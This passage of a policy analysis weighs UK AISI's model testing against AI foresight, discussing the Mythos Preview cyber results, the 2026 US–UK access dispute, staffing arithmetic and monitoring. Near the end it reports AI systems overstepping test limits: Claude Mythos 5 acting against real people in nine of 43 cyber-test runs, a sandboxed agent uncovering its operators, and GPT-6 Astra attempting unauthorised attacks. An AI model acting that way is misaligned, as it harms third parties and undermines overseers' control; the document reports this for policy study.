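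Much of this error came from failing to foresee how fast AI would speed up its own development. Anyone who extends a trend line faces the same problem, because they assume that the causes of past growth will continue at the same strength. If AI systems do more of the research each year, forecasts based on a steady trend will keep giving dates that are too late.

### The Mythos Preview case

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. It offered the model to selected organisations for defensive work instead of releasing it publicly. Some critics thought the company was exaggerating. Governments wanted independent verification, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, and AISI could compare the model with others it had tested since 2023.

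AISI had early access to Mythos Preview, which solved 73% of expert-level cyber tasks in the tests AISI published that month. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of its 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish AISI's second simulation, of an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

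AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* made no claim about well-protected organisations, because the test networks had no active defenders. AISI expected better results with more than the 100 million tokens it had allowed. A newer version of the model later completed both simulations. The April test had therefore correctly identified a major advance but underestimated its extent.

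In Britain, the government's obvious guide to what to expect was AISI's own series, which gave doubling times of eight months in the Trends Report and 4.7 months in the February estimate. Both got the direction right but underestimated the pace. AISI has since stressed that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber security tests, some of them AISI's, into one index and fitted a line to the results since early 2025. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. On the central estimate, an official following the line would have expected a model as strong as Mythos Preview in about November 2026.

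That official could not have had this exact line in March, though, because Epoch AI drew it in June, using harder tests that researchers had only recently released. On several older tests, the strongest models already had similar scores near the maximum, so the comparison that showed the full size of the jump came two months after the model.

Forecasters who followed general ability had some warning. The AI Futures Project's April update, which estimated faster progress in coding, appeared five days before the Mythos announcement. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI has said that cyber skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. If so, a government tracking AI progress on software tasks would have had reason to worry about hacking even without a cyber test.

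Officials in Washington had received general warnings for more than a year but were still caught unprepared. A particular model finally led them to act.

The responses came quickly. Anthropic had set up Project Glasswing, which included up to $100 million in credits for organisations to search their own software for flaws. The British ministers' letter to business leaders came eight days after the announcement. AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems, configure them securely and keep full logs. This advice would have been just as sound a year earlier, though the test made it more urgent.

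One measure of the defensive work is the number of serious flaws on public record, which across 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI cautioned that extra spending may explain part of the rise, since earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advance in finding them was less certain.

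Defenders had only about three weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview before the public could buy a model close to it. By 30 April GPT-5.5 was on general sale, and AISI had found it comparable to Mythos Preview on cyber tasks (Willison, 2026). The April version of Mythos Preview later did better than GPT-5.5 on harder tests.

### Matching information to decisions

A seven-month error is too large for some decisions but tolerable for others. The lead times in the table are rough and vary between governments.

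| Decision | Lead time | Most useful information | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether and how to release a model | Days to weeks | Tests of that model and its safeguards | May miss abilities |
| A campaign to patch software | Weeks to months | Test results, and how soon rivals and open-weight models catch up | Little time before others have the same ability |
| A budget for staff or training | One to several years | Trends in ability, cost and use | Trend may be too slow |
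| A law | A year or more, then years in force | Trends, plus tests that officials can update | Thresholds go out of date |

A forecast is almost useless for deciding whether to release a model, because an error of a few weeks is as long as the whole decision takes. A test is far more useful, but its result is a lower bound on the model's abilities. Safeguards therefore have to cover more than the abilities evaluators found, and Barnett and Thiergart pointed out that nobody knows how much more. Mythos Preview shows how much a test result can depend on the version tested.

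Defenders planning a patching campaign need test results to see which kinds of attack have become easier, and so where to start. They also need figures on how quickly other developers catch up, to estimate how long they have. In this case, a comparable model went on sale after three weeks, and an open-weight model, Kimi K3, managed the same simulated attack after about three months. An organisation that takes six months to update its systems could not have finished in either period, however good the test, so it would have had to start earlier, based on the trend.

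A precursor ability gives enough warning only if the gap before the dangerous ability is longer than the time needed to test, report and respond. Opus 4.6 got halfway through The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview, a model only months newer, completed it. A government that had treated the halfway result as a trigger could have used those months to contact infrastructure operators and find out who would need help, but not to recruit and train a new workforce.

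Budgets depend much more on trends. A government might time a two-year programme to train specialists so that it finishes when the trend indicates they will be needed. If the ability arrives seven months early, as Epoch AI's central estimate implies for Mythos Preview, nearly a third of the programme will remain. If it arrives 13 months early, at the upper end of the interval, more than half will remain. Waiting for a test would be worse, because training would begin only after the ability had arrived. The sensible response to an unreliable trend is to start earlier, plan for a range of dates, and hold back money that officials can release if new results are ahead of the trend.

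Compute thresholds can introduce the same errors into law. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to determine which developers it covers. McCandlish said that Anthropic had called this a starting point when it supported the bill. By June the company was recommending 10^25, even though it expected this to cover more of its own models than most rivals'. McCandlish warned that 10^26 alone could miss capable models, and said that reliance on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

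Lowering the threshold helps for a while, but algorithmic progress will make the new one outdated too. McCandlish wanted regulators to consider what models can actually do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single training run. Legislators could write the aim into law and let an agency update the tests and thresholds. Under a stricter proposal from Barnett and Thiergart, developers who rely on evaluations to show that a model is safe would have to publish the assumptions behind those evaluations and submit them to outside experts. If the experts found the assumptions inadequate, development would have to stop.

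Britain has so far relied on existing regulators, which the UK government says can respond flexibly to new capabilities in the settings where people use them. A test result may be enough to make a regulator act if it already has the powers it needs. Otherwise, ministers have to ask legislators for new powers before the dangerous model exists, with a trend as their evidence.

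## Whether testing has crowded out foresight

Most of what the institutes publish concerns tests, although budgets and laws depend on trends. Some people who want more foresight suspect that testing has taken staff and money away from it. To show this, they would need evidence that those resources would otherwise have gone to foresight. A shortage of foresight alone would not show this, because a government may never have meant to fund it.

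### Who makes the claim

Nobody has published a measurement of whether testing has crowded out foresight. Few writers have even claimed in print that it has, and most who come close are making a different criticism.

In May 2024, six months after AISI opened, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* described model evaluation as the "dominant approach" of the new institutes. It recommended that AISI work with regulators to test AI products in the settings where people use them, and called for legal powers to block unsafe releases. An institute that took this advice would do more testing and might have less time to monitor trends.

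In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), whose organisation, Eticas, audits algorithms, found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of working AI systems in the Global South over the past decade. They blamed the shortage mainly on funders who do not require audits. They also wrote that the institutes' mandates include no monitoring after release, so that "institutions built to govern AI's future have no tools for AI's present". This criticism is about what governments asked the institutes to do, so it would apply however large their budgets were. It is too sweeping, since AISI tests models after release and had published a large study of how people use AI agents a few months before the paper.

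Mulani and Whittlestone wanted institutes to add monitoring to their existing work, as did Stein and colleagues. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that AISI's operating model revolves around early access to models. They called AISI "highly effective" but worried about its dependence on companies' goodwill, and urged it to prove its value beyond its relationships with leading developers.

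Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, came closer to an argument about resources. He said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that evaluation cycles tend to lag behind deployment and that safety staffing at public bodies grows more slowly than private AI research. But a staff shortage limits both testing and foresight.

Testing could still plausibly displace other work, because tests have deadlines and are becoming more demanding. In July 2026 AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

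### Budgets and staff

The early institutes built their work around evaluations. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, studied the British, American and Japanese institutes. It identified research, standards and cooperation as their three functions and found evaluation central to all of them. The critics it cited thought the institutes too narrow, some because they neglected bias and fairness and others because they might harm innovation. The neglected subjects these critics named did not include monitoring or forecasting.

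UK AISI described its first year in much the same way. It said its work was assessing the safety of models, encouraging research on AI safety, and developing global standards with governments and companies. By October 2024 it had built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world.

Japan's institute, by contrast, announced that it would do no research and development of its own. The government set it up in February 2024 within an agency that promotes information technology. The institute planned to use other institutes' evaluations, survey AI safety, examine test methods, help write standards, and gather the latest information from industry and universities. Some of this is close to monitoring, but Araujo and colleagues found no forecasting programme in these plans. This suggests that testing is not the only obstacle to foresight, since Japan's institute left most of the testing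 to others and still planned no such programme.

Araujo and colleagues suggested that institutes publish an order of priorities and explain it. The AI Security Institute's research agenda partly does this. It favours risks that could cause severe harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI makes much worse, and solutions that a government body is best placed to deliver. These criteria help the institute choose between, for example, cyber security and fraud, but they do not cover how to divide effort between testing today's models and studying where AI is going.

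The published budgets do not show whether testing has crowded out foresight, because neither the AI Security Institute (AISI) nor the American centre has published a split between testing and other work. AISI reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million in grants. For comparison, the Ada Lovelace Institute put the cost of an established safety regulator at more than £100 million a year. The American centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

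In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, without saying how many years it would cover. HM Treasury said in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) that the money would support "testing and research", and mentioned testing new systems and developing technical standards. The same package included £10 million a year, listed separately, to study how AI will change jobs and industry.

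This suggests that testing may have brought AISI money it could not have raised for foresight. If AISI had stopped testing, ministers might have cut its budget instead of letting it hire forecasters. But AISI cannot easily spend testing money on other work, so a larger budget does not necessarily lead to more foresight.

AISI also cannot hire quickly, even when it has the money. Wallich described rigid promotion rules and long security checks, which can exclude experts who have not lived in Britain for long. Faster hiring arrangements have helped AISI recruit specialists despite paying less than industry. A foresight team would need some of these scarce specialists, but it would also need economists, statisticians and survey researchers, who are in less demand at AI companies. Testing and foresight therefore probably compete more for money and managers' time than for staff.

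At the American centre, staff turnover may explain any lack of foresight work better than testing does. In April 2026 the centre hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Other staff have left too. Such turnover would make foresight difficult even if the centre did no testing.

### What AISI has published

Without a published split of staff time, the best public evidence is what AISI has chosen to write about. UK AISI's blog lists 97 posts between February 2024 and 26 October 2026. The table counts each post once, by the main subject of its title and one-line description, under these rules:

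- Model tests report what particular models did in AISI's tests or experiments.
- Evaluation methods cover test design, new benchmarks, software and secure test facilities, even when a post includes some early results.
- Mitigation research covers safeguards, ways of controlling AI systems, defence, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting.
- Foresight covers the direction of AI as a whole, how people use it, and future risks. It includes trends that AISI drew from repeated tests.
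- Everything else is mostly partnerships, grants, events and progress reports.

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to 26 October) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model tests | 3 | 3 | 10 | 16 |
| Evaluation methods | 7 | 9 | 15 | 31 |
| Mitigation research | 2 | 11 | 6 | 19 |
| Foresight | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Everything else | 9 | 5 | 5 | 19 |
| All posts | 23 | 33 | 41 | 97 |

Testing dominates the posts on substantive work. Model tests and evaluation methods account for 47 of the 78, about four times as many as the 12 on foresight. Three of those 12 cover trends from repeated tests, including the summary of the Frontier AI Trends Report, so only nine come from other kinds of research.

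The changes over time give the crowding-out claim less support. Posts on tests and methods rose from 12 in 2025 to 25 in the first ten months of 2026, while foresight posts stayed at five. Foresight's share of substantive posts was 14% in 2024, 18% in 2025 and 14% in 2026. Mitigation research, the work on making AI safer, fell from eleven posts to six, so if testing displaced anything in 2026, it was more likely mitigation than foresight. Foresight may have slowed during the year, though, since only one of its five posts appeared after May.

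The counts are a rough guide to effort, because a post may describe two years of work or a single meeting. Another reader would also classify a few posts differently. A study of persuasion, for example, counts as a model test here because it measured what models could do, but it also bears on future social risks. Secrecy also keeps some work of both kinds out of the counts. AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, far more than it has written about individually. Beaumont reported that AISI had also run exercises with national security partners to help officials plan for emerging capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. Those exercises are clearly foresight, but the blog has no post about them.

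The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives monitoring more prominence in its description of itself than in its output. Its home page has listed "Monitoring the fast-moving landscape of AI development" first under technical research, ahead of evaluating risks.

### The foresight studies

The nine foresight posts that do not rest on repeated tests cover a wide range of questions, and several of them answer particular criticisms.

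The study that best answers Galdon Clavell and Magaard appeared in spring 2026. AISI analysed 177,000 tools for AI agents to find out what tasks agents were performing, and presented the analysis as a monitoring method. Agents act through tools, which are pieces of software that let them search a database, send a message or make a payment, so the tools developers build are a clue to what people want agents to do. Studying tools avoids some of the difficulty of collecting private conversations from AI companies. But tools are only a clue, because without usage figures, a popular tool counts the same as one nobody uses.

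A single round of the study cannot show a trend. If AISI repeated it every six months, officials could see whether agents were moving from writing software into, for instance, handling money. The blog shows no second round so far.

In autumn 2025 AISI published lessons from interviews with experts about what still prevented AI from automating most cognitive labour. Such interviews help an institute choose what to measure. If experts agree that a particular weakness is holding AI back, the institute can test for that weakness and treat its disappearance as a warning. The interviews are less useful for predicting dates, given how badly experts misjudged AI's progress on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

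AISI had paid for a similar exercise in 2024. Epoch AI interviewed AI researchers about how soon AI would automate their own work and why they disagreed, and asked them how to test for the relevant abilities. The subject was well chosen, because AI's effect on AI research later became the main reason the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. AISI includes AI's ability to do AI research among the areas it studies, but none of its later posts is mainly about the speed of that automation, and it published no regular measurements of that speed. Testing may have crowded out this work, or AISI may have lacked access to companies' internal data or chosen other priorities.

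AISI's work to track and prevent criminal uses of AI, which it described in mid-2025, is partly foresight and partly testing. According to its research agenda, staff work with the Home Office, police and security agencies to describe plausible ways for criminals to use AI. They then ask models questions about crime, and a second AI system marks each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or substantial help. AISI acknowledged that these tests used only text and single questions, and measured only whether a model complied. It planned to extend them to sound, images and video, and to study real criminal prompts with developers and police. The study of prompts would be a more direct form of monitoring, since it would show what criminals were asking for.

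In February 2026 AISI and the government's new Future of Work Unit reported a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks. Productivity experiments help predict which jobs will change, but a pilot on a few tasks cannot show how quickly employers will adopt AI. The Treasury later announced £10 million a year for research on jobs, which suggests that ministers wanted more of this work.

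AISI also studied how people use chatbots to find political information, set out its approach to the risks of real-world AI use, and coordinated the 2024 interim edition of the international scientific report on AI safety. In May 2026 it published a study of whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, repeated one of the study's conclusions, that some of the most useful techniques for monitoring AI systems could become less effective as AI develops.

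These are good subjects, but almost all the studies are one-off investigations. AISI has relied mainly on its own tests for the repeated measurement that Whittlestone and Clark wanted. The best-supported criticism is therefore that AISI does plenty of foresight research but very little regular monitoring outside those tests.

### A staffing example

Suppose an institute has 100 technical staff who each work 44 weeks a year, which gives it 4,400 person-weeks, and it tests 15 new models a year. Testing would leave no time for anything else if each model took about 293 person-weeks. Fifteen models a year is roughly AISI's average up to the end of 2025, but the staffing figures are invented.

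If 12 people spend five weeks on each model, including preparation and the final report, each test takes 60 person-weeks. Fifteen tests take 900 person-weeks, about a fifth of the institute's time. The table shows the effect of a larger testing workload.

| Models per year | Testers per model | Weeks per test | Person-weeks | Share of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 5 | 900 | 20% |
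| 30 | 12 | 5 | 1,800 | 41% |
| 30 | 12 | 8 | 2,880 | 65% |
| 30 | 18 | 8 | 4,320 | 98% |

Doubling the number of models, lengthening the tests by three weeks and adding six testers to each test would each be reasonable, but because the increases multiply, together they would take up almost all of the institute's capacity.

Staff must also write new tests and software. If 30 people did this all year, the total would rise from 20% to about half of staff time in the first row, and from 65% to about 95% in the third. This is a serious demand on staff time at AISI, whose largest group of posts concerns methods. Some of that work should save time later. AISI has released optstop, which ends test runs early when the results are clear, and Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an agent did.

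Even so, monitoring could take little staff time compared with testing. Mulani and Whittlestone thought three people could run their scheme for developers' reports, which would take 132 person-weeks, or 3% of the institute's time. A team of that size would fit in every row but the last, even with 30 people building tests. An institute as large as AISI could staff a small monitoring unit unless its testing had grown enormously, and if it has none, that is mostly by choice.

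A small institute has less choice about how to divide its staff between testing and monitoring. The US institute had around a dozen staff in 2024. Twelve people working 44 weeks a year have 528 person-weeks, so at 60 person-weeks per model they could test eight models a year and do almost nothing else. Assigning three people to monitoring would take a quarter of the staff.

Testing would also take up a larger share of a smaller institute's budget. Running AISI's main cyber tasks at one token limit costs about $15,000 per model. At 20 times that limit, running them on 15 models would cost about $4.5 million, which is roughly 6% of AISI's budget but 45% of the American centre's. If testing has crowded out foresight anywhere, it has most likely done so at the smaller institutes.

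Yearly averages also don't show busy periods. If three companies release models in the same month and each test needs 18 people, 54 of the 100 staff are busy at once, and managers have to take some of them from other projects. A pre-release test can't wait until next month the way a study of future crime can. Foresight work may therefore be postponed several times a year without anyone deciding that it matters less. A staff survey or a list of postponed projects could show how often this happens, but no institute has published either.

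One recent episode loosely fits this picture. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. In September the committee complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. AISI was dealing with the accident in its cyber tests for part of that time, but the delay may have had an ordinary administrative cause.

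### Whether foresight needs testers

Defenders of the institutes say that testing has improved foresight. Egan and colleagues' first recommendation for giving the government situational awareness was a stronger American centre for evaluation. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), drew on three years of testing and research to describe the problems developers now face. AISI concluded that risks were appearing earlier, during development, and that rapid progress had overtaken several of the practices companies use to manage them. Someone who had never tested a model would struggle to judge which practices were failing.

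Critics can answer that this described existing problems. AISI published it in October 2026, after progress had overtaken those practices. The May study of oversight is a better example for the defenders because it looked at how monitoring might weaken in future. Skill in testing also helps with only some questions. Knowing how to get dangerous help out of a model doesn't help someone estimate chip sales or predict how quickly hospitals will adopt AI.

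### Other units in government

Another reply is that AISI does not need to do foresight because other officials already do it. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government as a whole was preparing for emerging AI risks, including "the possibility of very rapid progress", and described AISI as one part of that effort.

Several British bodies besides the Central AI Risk Function contribute to foresight. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on science and long-term questions, published five scenarios for AI in 2030 shortly before the Bletchley summit. In 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre published an assessment of how AI would change cyber threats up to 2027, and it has since issued warnings based on newer models. The Future of Work Unit studies employment. This division makes sense because officials who know the labour market or the security services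 can ask better questions about them than AI researchers can.

Critics can reply that none of these publications regularly measures AI progress. Scenarios describe several possible futures so that officials can test their plans against them, but someone still has to check which one is coming true. The scenarios for 2030 were written before AISI had any series of test results, and an assessment that runs to 2027 is nearly out of date. The UK government also gave AISI in particular the job of minimising surprise. If several units each hold part of the answer, ministers may get no single account of how fast AI is advancing.

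In July 2026 Computer Weekly reported that AISI would move from the science ministry to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The move may make it easier for AISI to combine its findings with those of other departments. But a prime minister's office wants quick answers about whichever model is in the news, and that could lead staff to do more testing.

### Outside trackers

Defenders also point out that Epoch AI, METR and others already publish trends in AI compute and capabilities, so a government team would repeat their work. AISI can pay for what it needs, as it did with the Epoch AI interviews. Buying foresight this way takes little staff time. However, most of AISI's published grants have gone to other work, including 60 projects on aligning AI with human intentions and 20 on making society more resilient to AI.

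The outside groups are also short of resources. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting research, names METR, Epoch AI, Apollo Research, RAND and the British and American institutes among the bodies that cannot keep pace with frontier development. It recommends lasting public support for continuous evaluation instead of one-off grants. The review supports critics who doubt that outsiders can do the job alone, but not a shift of money from testing to foresight.

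Outsiders' estimates of compute can also be wrong, as Anthropic's December disclosure showed. A government might get the real figures by asking the company, but the company could refuse under the present voluntary arrangements.

Araujo and colleagues suggested dividing the work between countries instead. Japan and the Netherlands, which are important to the chip supply, could specialise in the governance of computing power, while Britain and Canada concentrated on research. One national institute could then follow chips and data centres for the whole network, so Britain would not have to take people off cyber tests to do it. Araujo and colleagues warned that this division would complicate the exchange of information, especially where one institute is part of a regulator and another only does research. Each country would also rely on another government for some of its warnings about AI risks.

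## How far each approach depends on access that can be withheld

In September 2026, Britain saw the risk of relying on another government for warnings about AI. For about a month, its AI security institute could not count on seeing the newest American models before release, because the White House wanted the developers to let American agencies see them first.

AISI cannot force developers to share their models. It tests unreleased models with the companies' agreement, which also determines how long the tests last and which version AISI gets. Once a model is on sale, AISI can buy access like any other customer, but that version has safeguards and may refuse the requests needed for biological and cyber tests. Losing early access therefore does the most harm to tests of dangerous abilities.

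Voluntary cooperation has limits even when a company hands over its model. In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI's work invaluable but stressed that AISI is not a regulator. The committee warned that companies need not disclose incidents or act when AISI disagrees with them about a model's safety.

### The September request

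American control over new models had been tightening for months. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was choosing which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg reported that at one point in 2026 the government also stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

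In early September, for the first time, Anthropic released a model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to AISI, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The decision looked like the company's own, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. In its announcement, Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access.

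On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing them with partners. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request on 25 September.

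The White House reversed its position within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models without coming into conflict with the administration. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) covered the story but gave no official explanation for the change.

AISI missed the chance to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that it also stood to miss the models launched on 22 September. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Anthropic's models it lasted at least 32 days, counting from 9 September. AISI's quickest set of automated tests took one to two weeks in 2024, so either interruption was long enough to lose a whole round of testing. In April,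 the public could buy a model close to Mythos Preview about three weeks after Preview was announced, so a 17-day delay would have used up most of the time defenders had.

The stated reason is easier to accept for Mythos 5.1 than for the others. Officials may reasonably want to patch their own networks before anyone else studies a model with unusual hacking skills. But customers could buy Opus 5.5 from 22 September, so withholding it from an ally's testers after that date protected little, unless officials were worried about versions without safeguards.

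AISI continued its work. On 28 September it published a study of another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, and by December it was reporting tests of OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off, which only OpenAI can arrange.

A British law might not have prevented the episode. The committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's framework, but also noted that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would work on a reluctant company, but a willing company whose own government had told it to wait would face conflicting demands and might delay its British launch.

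### Work that needs no early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded in November that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted and should build up other roles.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri wanted AISI to support the British companies that check AI systems for customers. AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, is free, and several other national institutes already use it, including the American one. With steady government funding, it could become the industry's standard tool and make it cheaper to start a testing company. AISI could also set the requirements for firms that assess AI for power stations and other critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation body could then certify the firms that meet them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cited a government estimate that the British industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030.

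Cavanaugh and Camilleri also wanted AISI to take on research that commercial testers neglect, such as technology for identifying AI agents and tracing their actions, and methods for verifying claims about AI systems. They thought Britain could act as an honest broker here because AISI belongs to neither of the AI superpowers.

None of this work requires an unreleased model, so a foreign government could not stop it by having access withheld. Better AI testing companies would make AI products safer to buy, but they would not tell a minister in April that a new model can break into a company network. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accepted that the first role would need a political decision to widen AISI's mandate, and warned against overstretching its technical staff. They did not propose that AISI use the freed capacity to measure trends, although much of that work needs no privileged access either.

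### The American centre

The American government can insist on seeing new American models first, but the public now learns very little from its tests. In July the US centre, then called CAISI, was still publishing results, including a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI. By August, according to ABC News, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain systems performed. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

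The centre's management changed over the same period. Around April the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited two White House officials to help run it, Reuters reported, citing The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Cairncross's office had asked the companies to keep their models from British testers. The head of NIST is also the centre's acting director.

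Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could change or tone down the centre's findings to suit the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the work. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Fist and colleagues had asked for a direct line to a senior official for much the same reason. A direct line would only pass finished results to that official, whereas Kratsios and Cairncross would also be in charge of the people producing them.

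The centre's silence makes it hard to know who is right. It also weakens one of the main arguments for government testing, which is that an independent body can check what companies say about their own models. Unpublished tests may still lead a developer to repair a fault or an agency to change its plans. But other researchers cannot check the methods, and nobody outside government can use the results to track trends.

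The US centre's knowledge also depends on companies' consent. Leading companies began voluntarily sharing details of their models with it under President Biden. In September 2026 President Trump asked them to join a voluntary safety pact and practise "tremendous self-policing". By early November the administration had not explained how it would check that they were doing so.

### The cost of a testing accident

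AISI's own accident interrupted its tests for longer than the White House did. The accident, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), happened during a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

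The same conditions made the test both informative and dangerous. AISI deliberately left internet access on, as it normally does, because a real attacker would have it. The cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models were off, because testers learn little about a model's ability to attack if it refuses to try. An institute with access only to the public version would have run a safer but less useful test.

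AISI published its report on 4 August and announced on 1 October that most of its evaluation work could resume, so its riskiest cyber tests stopped for around two months. Several of its teams worked on the repairs, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. The pause overlapped with the access dispute, so even if Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1 in early September, AISI could not have run its highest-risk cyber tests on it.

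There had been a smaller warning in the spring, when UK AISI's engineers put an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated space for running untrusted software, to see what it could learn about its surroundings. UK AISI reported that, despite its initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. UK AISI called this one of several accidents across the sector in which agents did things during tests that their operators had not intended.

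The accident also led to useful research. The GPT-6 Astra study simulated this kind of situation, with no real targets, and found that the model attempted unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

Most trend monitoring carries no such danger, because counting chips or running a survey cannot cause an attack. Trends built from repeated tests are the exception. A pause in testing interrupts them, and stricter internet controls may make later results hard to compare with earlier ones.

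### What tests before release miss

Checking a model from outside at release used to make sense, because most of the risk began then. Developers now use new models inside their own companies first, possibly for weeks or months, so a test in the last two weeks before release comes after this internal use.

The AI Security Institute took a similar view in its October post on best practice, and OpenAI had gone further two weeks before. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company hoped these would eventually resemble the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, but acknowledged that such cases would be harder to make for AI models.

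An outside body can examine this earlier stage only from inside the company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. They would look at how the company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are pursuing the goals their developers intended. The assessments would run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns. The chief executives of frontier companies have recently committed to hosting such assessments.

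This would fill the gap better than more tests before release, but it would make evaluators more dependent on developers. A company that can withhold a model can also ask visiting evaluators to leave or restrict what they publish. Anthropic, for example, cut much of the evidence from the public version of METR's October assessment.

Institutes need the developer's consent to test an open-weight model before release. Nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded, so findings made after release can only help people defend themselves.

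Even a good test result before an open-weight release may not hold afterwards. In October AISI studied open-weight models of proteins whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked without removing too much else, but its effect did not necessarily last through fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so an institute has to test what happens when someone tries to undo the safeguard.

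Closed models also change after launch, as developers update them and customers connect them to new tools. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an early critique of the institutes' approach by a researcher at the Centre for Future Generations think tank, pointed out that fine-tuning could remove a model's safety measures for as little as $200. It also warned that future agents might keep learning while in use, so that a test would describe a system that no longer existed.

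CFG's researcher wanted governments to decide which systems were too dangerous to build and to demand guarantees before development began. To enforce this, a government would have to learn about large training runs in advance through monitoring.

### What monitors can learn without permission

Institutes can monitor much of the AI industry without developers' permission. Chipmakers report their revenue to investors, and stock market rules would make it hard for them to stop. Researchers can download open-weight models and measure them. Pollsters can ask people how they use AI. Institutes can study the tools that developers build for AI agents, as AISI did.

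Developers keep most of the remaining information to themselves, including how much compute a closed model took to train and how many chips go to research. They also hold the best records of how customers use their models, how much AI speeds up their own work, and what has gone wrong inside the company. A government would need this information to foresee the next leading model.

Companies can block model testing more easily than trend monitoring, but errors in monitoring are harder to notice. If a developer withholds a model, the institute has no result, and everyone can see the gap. When compute figures are withheld, analysts estimate them, and the estimates go into charts, forecasts and sometimes laws. Outsiders overestimated the compute behind many of Anthropic's 2026 models, and the public learned this only in December, when the company chose to disclose it.

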